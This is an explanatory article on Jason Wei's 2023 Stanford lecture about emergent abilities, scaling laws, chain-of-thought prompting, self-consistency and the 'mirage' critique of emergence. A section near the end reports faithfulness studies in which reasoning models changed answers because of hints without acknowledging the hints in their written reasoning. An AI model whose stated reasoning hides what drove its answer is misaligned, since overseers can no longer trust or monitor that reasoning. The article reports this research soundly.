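# Jason Wei's 2023 Stanford CS25 lecture on emergent abilities and scaling in large language models

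## The lecture and its definition of emergent abilities

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Larger models predict better, and much of the improvement follows a smooth curve that researchers can extend to models not yet built. Some abilities do not seem to follow this curve. For example, small and somewhat larger models fail to add three-digit numbers, but at some size models begin to get the right answers. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and they disagree about how abrupt the change is and whether anyone could have predicted it.

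Jason Wei, then a research scientist at Google Brain, made the case for emergent abilities on 24 January 2023 in a guest lecture to CS25, a Stanford seminar on transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and its successors. The course schedule lists three recommended papers for that week: *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), a second on chain-of-thought prompting, and a third on training models to follow written instructions. Wei was first author of the first two, and the lecture covers them in order. Emergent abilities and questions about them fill the first 37 minutes of the recording, Stanford CS25's *Emergent Abilities and Scaling in LLMs*. The rest is mostly about chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples given to a model show the reasoning steps before the answer. Wei counts this, too, among the things that work only in large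 models.

### Prediction, prompts and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. People can phrase a wide range of tasks as text to continue. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and Rishi Bommasani give the example of translation, where the user types "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and the model finishes the sentence.

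Most of the tests in the lecture use few-shot prompting, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised along with OpenAI's model GPT-3. The experimenter puts some solved examples in the input, adds one unsolved case, and lets the model continue. Wei's illustration was a film review with its label, followed by a new review, which the model labels by producing "positive" or "negative" as its next token. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens. The method is called one-shot when the input has one example and zero-shot when it has only an instruction. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas in fine-tuning, the older method, developers train the model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task.

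The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A lower loss is better. A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of about 10.8.

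### Scale and scaling laws

Researchers measure the scale of a model in three ways: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the training compute $C$, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. The three are linked. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so the total is six:

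$$C \approx 6ND.$$

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about $6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11})$, or roughly $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. The rule leaves out the transformer's attention operation, which Brown and colleagues put at under 10% of the total. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years for that much computation. When an audience member asked what $10^{24}$ FLOPs means physically, Wei said it was roughly six weeks on two "pods" of Google's chips, each pod equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors.

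Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on scale. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that loss falls as a power of each measure of scale so long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For parameters (not counting those that merely encode tokens and their positions) the fitted law is

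$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

Each doubling of the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, about 0.95. By the same formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute spent as efficiently as possible. Kaplan and colleagues found that depth and width hardly affected the loss when the number of parameters was fixed.

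These laws are fitted to observations, and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy falls as a power law. They are useful because a developer can train a few small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one. But loss is an average over all the tokens of a test text, and very few of those tokens involve three-digit sums, so a model could go from very bad at arithmetic to good at it with little change in the average. Developers who know that their next model's loss will be 5% lower still can't tell from that which downstream tasks (the tests people set a trained model) it will manage. Wei opened the lecture with Kaplan's curves to draw this contrast, which Wei and Tay (2022) had drawn two months earlier in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*.

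### The definition and the working test

Wei defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models do not. The wider idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Wei and colleagues describe emergence in general as a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a change in quantity, wording they adapted from a 2022 post by Jacob Steinhardt. Wei borrowed two of Steinhardt's examples for the lecture. Uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when there is a large amount of it, packed densely enough. DNA can encode a genome, while small molecules such as calcium cannot usefully encode information.

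A student objected that "ability", unlike size, is not easy to measure. Wei answered with a working test: a few-shot task is emergent if small models score no better than random guessing and large models score above it. Random guessing scores 25% on a four-choice exam and practically zero on a task where the model must write out a number. The paper's version is stricter because it requires near-random scores up to some scale and scores *well* above random after it.

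Wei and colleagues infer from the definition that nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If every small model scores 25%, a line through their scores stays at 25% and fails to predict the improvement in larger models. The definition does not rule out that some other measurement of the same small models might help predict the ability, and much of the later dispute is about whether such a measurement exists.

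### Reading the plots

The evidence is a set of plots, one for each task. The horizontal axis shows training compute, with each step a tenfold increase, and the vertical axis shows the score. Wei stressed in the lecture that each point is a separate, fully trained model, not a stage in one model's training. Each line joins models of one family, such as the eight sizes of GPT-3. An emergent ability appears as a flat stretch at chance level followed by a rise.

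Plots against the number of parameters look much the same as plots against training compute, because most model families use about the same amount of data at every size. DeepMind's Chinchilla is an exception. It has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used similar compute. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that no single number fully measures scale.

The plainest example is arithmetic. One task in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, asks for three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores jump with the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jump at about $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Another example is MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams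 in subjects from mathematics to law. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with around $10^{22}$ FLOPs or less do no better than guessing on average, while the largest model in each family, trained with $3$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, does far better.

How precisely a plot can show the suddenness of the rise depends on how closely the models are spaced in compute. Wei and colleagues list the compute for each model, so the spacing is easy to calculate.

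| Task | Family | Last model near chance | First model well above chance | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 2 times |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
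| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

GPT-3's arithmetic performance changes within one doubling of compute, but the MMLU result is much weaker evidence of suddenness. The MMLU plots include no Chinchilla model between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and a steady climb across that gap would produce the same two points as a sudden jump. The plots do show that the small models' scores gave no indication of the large models' scores, which is all the definition requires.

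The history of the table's last row, Word in Context, supports Wei's case. In this task, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at it with one example in the prompt, even at full size. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Chinchilla failed as well. Then Google trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction, with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM scored above chance, so Brown and colleagues had drawn the wrong conclusion from GPT-3's flat results.

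Wei also showed a task on which performance falls and then recovers as models get larger. The prompt tells the model to repeat the sentence "All that glisters is not glib". A small model, which has not learned the proverb, copies the sentence correctly. A medium-sized model has learned it and writes "gold" instead of "glib". PaLM, the largest, has also learned the proverb but still follows the instruction. Extrapolating from the small and medium models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

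### Counting emergent tasks by hand

Because a few striking plots could be lucky cases, Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench by the shape of their curves. Their published lists contain 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly with scale, 67 emergent tasks, 45 flat tasks on which no model beat chance, and 40 that fitted none of these categories, often because the scores were noisy or unrelated to model size. Of the emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and the other 42 only with PaLM. By this count emergence is common, since about a third of the tasks showed it, more than improved smoothly.

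The count rests on judgement. Wei and colleagues set no numerical cut-off for "near-random" because they thought any rule would carry the same subjective bias. Two co-authors looked at the curves together and marked a task as emergent only when both were confident. They published every label, so anyone can check them, but they did not have outsiders label the tasks independently, which would have shown how much the count depends on the labeller. Some of the curves are also noisy. The task on logical arguments, one of the 67, has only 32 questions, so its scores have a standard error of up to nine percentage points.

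Wei and colleagues expected reasoning tasks to stand out as emergent, but they found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics had a rather low share of emergent tasks, although arithmetic supplied some of the first examples. The lists classify "modified arithmetic" as emergent and five versions of "simple arithmetic" as smooth. Whether arithmetic is emergent seems to depend a good deal on the sums and format used in the test.

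The total also depends on what counts as a single ability. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* counts 51 MMLU subjects separately and adds them to the 67 BIG-Bench tasks and 19 tasks and techniques from other papers. For 44 of the 51 subjects, the evidence is the step from the smaller Chinchilla to the larger one, so nearly a third of the list depends on the widest gap in the table above. The total is best read as a sign that there are many examples.

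### Techniques that help only large models

The definition covers techniques as well as tasks. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it has no effect or hurts performance on smaller models but helps once the model is large enough. Of these techniques, Wei spends the most time in the lecture on chain-of-thought prompting.

An earlier example in the lecture was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two responses from a model and developers train the model to produce the kind of response people prefer. Wei showed a plot in which this training lowered small models' scores on zero-shot tasks and raised large models' scores. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report the same pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They averaged accuracy over seven standard benchmarks, none of which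 tests what the human raters were judging. Their small models lost accuracy after the training, which they call an alignment tax, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained. When the prompt included solved examples, the large models neither gained nor lost accuracy, so the benefit depends on the prompt as well as on model size.

Wei concluded that a laboratory that tests only small models may discard a method that works on larger ones. Bai and colleagues make the same point about alignment research, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The size at which a method starts to help varies widely, so "large" in the definition means only larger than the models that fail. Wei and colleagues collected results in which fine-tuning on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters but helped those with 68 billion. Training a model to write out intermediate results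 in eight-digit addition helped from 40 million parameters up, which is tiny by 2022 standards.

### Emergence as an argument for scaling

Towards the end of the first half of the lecture, Wei said that emergence is an implicit argument for continuing to scale up language models, because scaling produces abilities that are very hard to find in any other way. The argument mattered because scaling is expensive and because, as he recalled, many people a year earlier had not believed that size alone could improve results on certain tasks. He illustrated it with a rough diagram in which the range of things a model can do widens with its size. After moving to OpenAI, he used a similar picture on a slide in *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024), which runs from correct grammar and basic facts up to writing a novel and doing scientific research.

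The argument is an induction from past cases. Larger models have repeatedly done things that smaller ones could not, so still larger ones probably will too. In his list of 137 abilities, Wei says that further scaling would unlock more. Wei and his colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they allow that some abilities may never emerge, that others may emerge but level off before becoming useful, and that scaling may reach hardware limits first. The induction also doesn't identify which abilities to expect, so a developer who relies on it is paying for scaling without knowing what it will bring. Some new abilities may be unwelcome. In answer to a question, Wei said that Anthropic, which he described as an AI company centred on safety, was interested in emergence for that reason. He also named prediction as a promising research subject on which he had seen little recent work.

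Wei did not think the argument applied everywhere. In his view, a single large model that can do many tasks is a step towards general intelligence, but it is expensive to build and slow to run. Many commercial products instead need a small, fast model for one task. The makers of Google Translate know exactly what the task is, may have a million pairs of English and Spanish sentences to train on, and have users who will not wait several seconds for a translation. A very small model trained on those sentences does the job with little compute, and they don't care whether new abilities would emerge in a larger one.

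## Chain-of-thought prompting and its dependence on scale

Chain-of-thought prompting is few-shot prompting in which each solved example shows the steps that lead to its answer. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Wei demonstrated it with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) prints a standard prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt side by side. Both begin with an example about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only Roger's answer, 11, and the model then answers the apple question with 27. The chain-of-thought prompt explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

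Wei and his colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. Earlier researchers had taught models to write out steps by training them on large collections of worked solutions, which are expensive to produce.

Wei said it was an open question why the method works, but he offered two intuitions. The first is that writing out steps gives the model more computation before it answers. Asking for the answer straight away is like giving a person half a second to answer a maths question, because the model has only one pass through its network before it must answer. If it writes steps first, it makes another pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. The second intuition is that the model recombines small skills from its training. It has probably never seen the BIG-Bench task "navigate", which asks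 whether a list of turns and steps leads back to the starting point. But it may have learned that five steps forward means adding five, and the examples may help it combine such skills.

### Results by model size

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
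|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Prompting the small models to write out their steps made them slightly worse. The smallest LaMDA model that improved took about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train, and the smallest PaLM model that improved took about $2.9 \times 10^{23}$. With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous best result of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions.

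Wei and colleagues conclude that the gain appears only at around 100 billion parameters. In their own results it appears at a smaller size, since PaLM's score tripled at 62 billion. The comparison includes no PaLM model between 8 and 62 billion, so the gain could begin anywhere in that range. The GPT-3 results also don't isolate the effect of size, because the largest model came from a newer series than the smaller ones.

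According to Wei, small models tend to repeat themselves, lose track of the reasoning or never reach a final answer. He and his colleagues also read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a substantial share of each kind. One question was how many 6-inch pieces you can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6.

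The benefit also depends on how many steps a problem needs. On one-step word problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps. On a set of problems that need several steps, writing them out raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

### BIG-Bench Hard and other languages

Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, tried the method on a wider range of problems. They picked 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which no published model had beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, beat the average rater on 5 of the 23 when it gave bare answers and on 17 when it wrote out steps. PaLM did so on 10 with steps. (Later models have largely exhausted the test.)

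Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) found in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* that Codex's high average came from large gains on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. On tasks closer to ordinary language, the steps helped only modestly or hurt performance. Some of the questions also have shortcuts. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) gives the example of a task on identifying shapes from drawing commands, where three "L" commands always mean a triangle.

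On multi-step arithmetic, one of the 23 tasks, models that had to answer immediately got almost none of the problems right, but the best got about half right when they wrote out their steps. This matters for the wider argument about emergence because a flat curve may show only that the prompt was poor. Wei and his colleagues accept this and describe standard prompting as a lower bound on what a model can do.

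The lecture's most surprising result came from chain-of-thought prompting in other languages. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) tested models on 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. Averaged over these and English, the largest PaLM solved 18.6% when prompted for answers alone, 48.1% with reasoning steps in the language of the question and 51.3% with steps in English. With Bengali steps, it solved 46% of the Bengali problems, although Bengali made up only 0.006% of its training text. Wei took this as a sign that the model learns to reason somewhat independently of language. GPT-3 is a counterexample, since it solved 53.6% of the problems in English but only 6.4% in Bengali. As in English, small models failed, and PaLM's scores became substantial only at 62 billion parameters.

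### Self-consistency

A model normally writes one chain, choosing the most probable token each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced that single attempt with a vote:

1. Give the model an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Let it answer many times (40 in the main experiments), picking tokens partly at random so that the chains differ.
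3. Discard the reasoning, keep each final answer $a_i$, and choose the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{40} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

The idea is that different valid chains of thought often reach the same right answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different wrong answers. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. PaLM's most probable chain left out the second stop and gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles. Two of the sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles, by different calculations.

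On GSM8K, voting raised the largest PaLM model's score from 56.5% to 74.4%. It helped weak models much less. UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%, and it scored zero on a letter-joining task with or without voting.

Sampling 40 chains takes about 40 times as much computation as sampling one. Wang and colleagues say that 5 or 10 give most of the gain, while Wei suggested about 16 in the lecture. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays. Agreement among the chains provides a useful measure of confidence, since the model was more often right when more of them agreed.

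### Are the extra tokens enough?

A student asked Wei whether any extra tokens before the answer would help, simply by giving the model more computation. Wei said that his team had tried filler, such as a row of X's, and it had not worked. Another student asked about giving the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Wei said that this did not work as well either, though it depended on the task.

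The 2022 paper bears him out. Its filler was a row of dots, and these are the scores, in per cent, for the largest LaMDA model:

| Prompt | GSM8K | Joining last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

In the second task, the model gives the last letters of the words in a name, and in the third, it determines whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not. The examples in the answer-first prompt contain the same reasoning as those in the successful prompt, so the improvement depends on the model writing the steps before it answers.

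The dots are a weaker control because Wei and colleagues used only one for each character of the equation that solves the problem. An equation is far shorter than a paragraph of reasoning, so the dots gave the model less extra computation than a real chain of thought would. LaMDA also had not been trained to use them. The result shows that a short row of dots does not help an ordinary model, but extra computation could still be part of why chain-of-thought prompting works.

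A third question was whether the steps must be real reasoning, or whether something more random with the same structure would work. Wei said he would be surprised if it did. Six months later, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that something close to this did work. They rewrote the examples for all 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks so that the reasoning was invalid but the final answers were still correct. In one example, the steps conclude that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. On average, Codex did best with valid examples, nearly as well with invalid ones, and worst with examples that gave only the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the original hand-written examples for three tasks, which Suzgun's team confirmed.

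This result comes from one model, Codex, which was scored only on its final answers, so it may have written sound steps of its own after reading unsound ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning with random ones. LaMDA's GSM8K score fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. Both findings fit Wei's second intuition. The examples seem to prompt the model to work step by step with skills it already has, without having to teach it the logic.

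### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

An online viewer asked whether chains of thought could be used to interpret very advanced AI systems. Wei replied that there is no guarantee the chain shows how the model arrives at its answer, but that it is often useful for finding out why a model gets a question wrong.

Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them, but a model could write a sound derivation and still reach its answer some other way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts a chain as faithful only if the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. One way to test this is to alter the chain, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes.

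Another common test uses hints. *CRoS* (2026) starts with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, then adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The researchers keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint evidently caused the switch. A second model then judges whether the first model acknowledges the hint's influence in its chain of thought. The score is the share of switched answers with such an acknowledgment.

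Results vary widely, even for a single model. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged the hint in 39% of the answers it had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the figure at 74.8%. Studies differ in the hints they use and in whether the hints point to right or wrong answers, so neither number is a fixed property of the model. Even at the higher rate, the model's reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers it had influenced.

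Models trained to reason do seem better in this respect than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often, across different types of cue. But hint tests are weak evidence about problems with no hint in them, particularly those too hard to solve without writing out the steps.

### Reasoning models and small models

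Wei's method did not change the model's parameters. When asked whether chains of thought could be used for fine-tuning, he said yes, but that collecting the written steps could be expensive. Reinforcement learning has since removed much of that cost. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Models trained this way write long chains of thought without needing worked examples in the prompt.

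Small models can then learn from the large ones' output, a process called distillation. Wei told a questioner that a large model could generate data for fine-tuning a small one, and that the ability would probably then appear in the small model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning small models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with the company DeepSeek's large model. One of the resulting models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students that is much harder than GSM8K. Distillation accounts for only part of this result, since the small model had already had extensive training in mathematics.

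Wei said in the lecture that 100 billion parameters was just the threshold observed so far for step-by-step reasoning, and that better data and algorithms could probably lower it. A 7-billion-parameter model that can reason step by step is consistent with his account, though it does show that needing about 100 billion parameters is not a general rule.

Some models below that size threshold came close to GPT-3's score even without distillation. *mCoT* (2024) lists few-shot scores on the 250 English problems from the multilingual test, where two general models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen, scored 45.6% and 51.2%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 53.6% with written steps two years earlier.

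The threshold in training compute has held up better than the one in parameters. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs by the $6ND$ rule, which is close to where LaMDA began to gain. This Llama 2 model scored 19.6% on the same problems. Many newer small models have also had a great deal of training.

Wei also said that developers can use distillation to train a small model to imitate a behaviour only if they already know which behaviour they want, and that they often find that out by building a large model first.

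## Whether emergence comes from the choice of metric

While Wei was explaining the task of repeating "All that glisters is not glib", a listener objected that such results depend on the scoring, since giving credit only for a perfect answer makes the measurement very sparse. Wei called this a really good point and agreed that some tasks might not look emergent with partial credit, but said the same jump often still appears. He had just shown a BIG-Bench task in which the model writes an English sentence in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). Its metric, BLEU, gives partial credit by measuring how many short sequences of words the output shares with a reference answer. Scores stayed flat as models grew, then rose.

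Wei and colleagues had raised the same objection in their 2022 paper, warning that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small improvements look like emergence. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tasks.

On 28 April 2023, three months after the lecture, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which turned the objection into a mathematical model and tested it. In a 2024 AIhub interview, also titled *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Miranda recalls that he and Schaeffer were not satisfied with the professors' answers when emergent abilities were discussed in a class, which he does not name.

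People in this dispute tend to confuse three claims: that the jump is sharp, that nobody could have predicted it, and that it reflects a change inside the model, such as learning a new procedure. Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities by sharpness and unpredictability, while Wei's definition does not require sharpness.

### How exact match can produce a jump

Suppose a model's cross-entropy loss on each token of the correct answer is $\ell$. Its probability of producing that token is then $p = e^{-\ell}$. If the answer has $L$ tokens and each is right or wrong independently of the others,

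$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same improvement:

| Chance of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |

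Each row has one fewer wrong token on average than the previous row. The first step adds about 3 percentage points to exact match, and the last adds 42. If a model family has only a few sizes, the last step looks like a sudden new ability.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model with $p = 0.3$ should answer about one question in 400 correctly, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about 78% of the time. The researcher then concludes that the model cannot do the task at all.

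The independence assumption is false. In an addition problem, for example, a missed carry can make several digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, since the answer may be a single token. The usual metric gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.27 to 0.23. But a test score averages many questions, so it jumps only if many of them switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

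The argument also depends on loss falling smoothly on the task itself, which the general scaling laws do not guarantee. If loss fell only as fast as in Kaplan's law for parameters, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 would require tens of billions of times as many parameters. Loss on arithmetic must therefore fall much faster than average loss at some point, and only measurements on arithmetic can show whether it does so gradually.

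### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when scored by exact match. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer, performance improved gradually with model size. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even by exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as $p^L$ predicts.

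So the small models had some skill that the usual scores missed. The evidence that this skill grows smoothly is weaker. None of the four models is between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters in size, and Wei's plot puts GPT-3's jump in arithmetic at 13 billion, within that gap. Data points that far apart can hide a jump or make one look sharper than it is.

Their second test used BIG-Bench. Among the tasks that Wei had labelled emergent by hand, more than 92% of the cases used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence in these labels. But that comparison ignores how many tasks use each metric. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most emergent tasks will too, whatever causes emergence. Some of the other 37 metrics, such as a gender bias score, seem to have been made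 for very few tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues have better evidence from Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs on BIG-Bench were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice grade and changed only the metric, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared.

For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. They got a similar jump with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was right. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models were created that way.

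Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They write that some reported emergent abilities appear to result from the analysis, and they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Wei's reply

In his May 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Miranda answers in the AIhub interview that school exams do give partial credit, and that nobody decides a pupil can't do maths because of one forgotten carry. Both are reasonable positions on what a test is for, but they don't settle whether the model changed abruptly.

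Wei also says a smooth metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict when exact match will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His own team had tried something close to this in 2022. On six tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, they found that loss was already improving in models that scored no better than chance. This supports the critics, since the small models were improving in a way the scores did not show. But the team still could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would rise.

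The three multiple-choice tasks among the six suggest why. As the models grew, loss fell on the wrong options as well as the correct one, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at about the model size where accuracy rose. A falling loss on the correct answer therefore did not mean that a model was getting better at telling it from the wrong ones.

Wei also denies that smoother metrics always remove the jump. On IPA transliteration, the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. This is his strongest example, because it is the kind of continuous metric that the critics recommend. A single kink in one model family's curve doesn't establish a general pattern, but exact-match scoring cannot have caused it.

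His other examples used BLEU and two more partial-credit metrics, ROUGE and BLEURT, on three tasks that require written answers. Performance still rose sharply at the same model size. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that BLEU and ROUGE scores can themselves change sharply. BLEU multiplies the scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the total zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero, since it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU and the version of ROUGE that BIG-Bench uses both fell steeply when the chance of an error on each token rose from 5% to 10%. This weakens Wei's answer to the listener in the lecture, because a metric can give partial credit and still make a gradual improvement look steeper than it is. The appendix does not cover BLEURT, and its argument does not apply to the kink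 in the loss.

Other critics had attributed emergence to the plots, which use a logarithmic horizontal axis and include few models. Wei redrew the arithmetic plot with a linear horizontal axis, and the rise from 7 to 13 billion parameters remained. He concedes that the rise might look continuous with enough intermediate sizes, but he thinks that would not help anyone extrapolating from only the flat part of the curve.

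### Tasks on which scores fall before they rise

Wei doubted that a different metric could explain away U-shaped scaling, where performance gets worse over several model sizes and then recovers. His examples came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Tay and Le tested the first four winning tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times the compute of the models in the contest. On the task of repeating altered quotations, PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters scored 97%, 86%, 81% and 100%.

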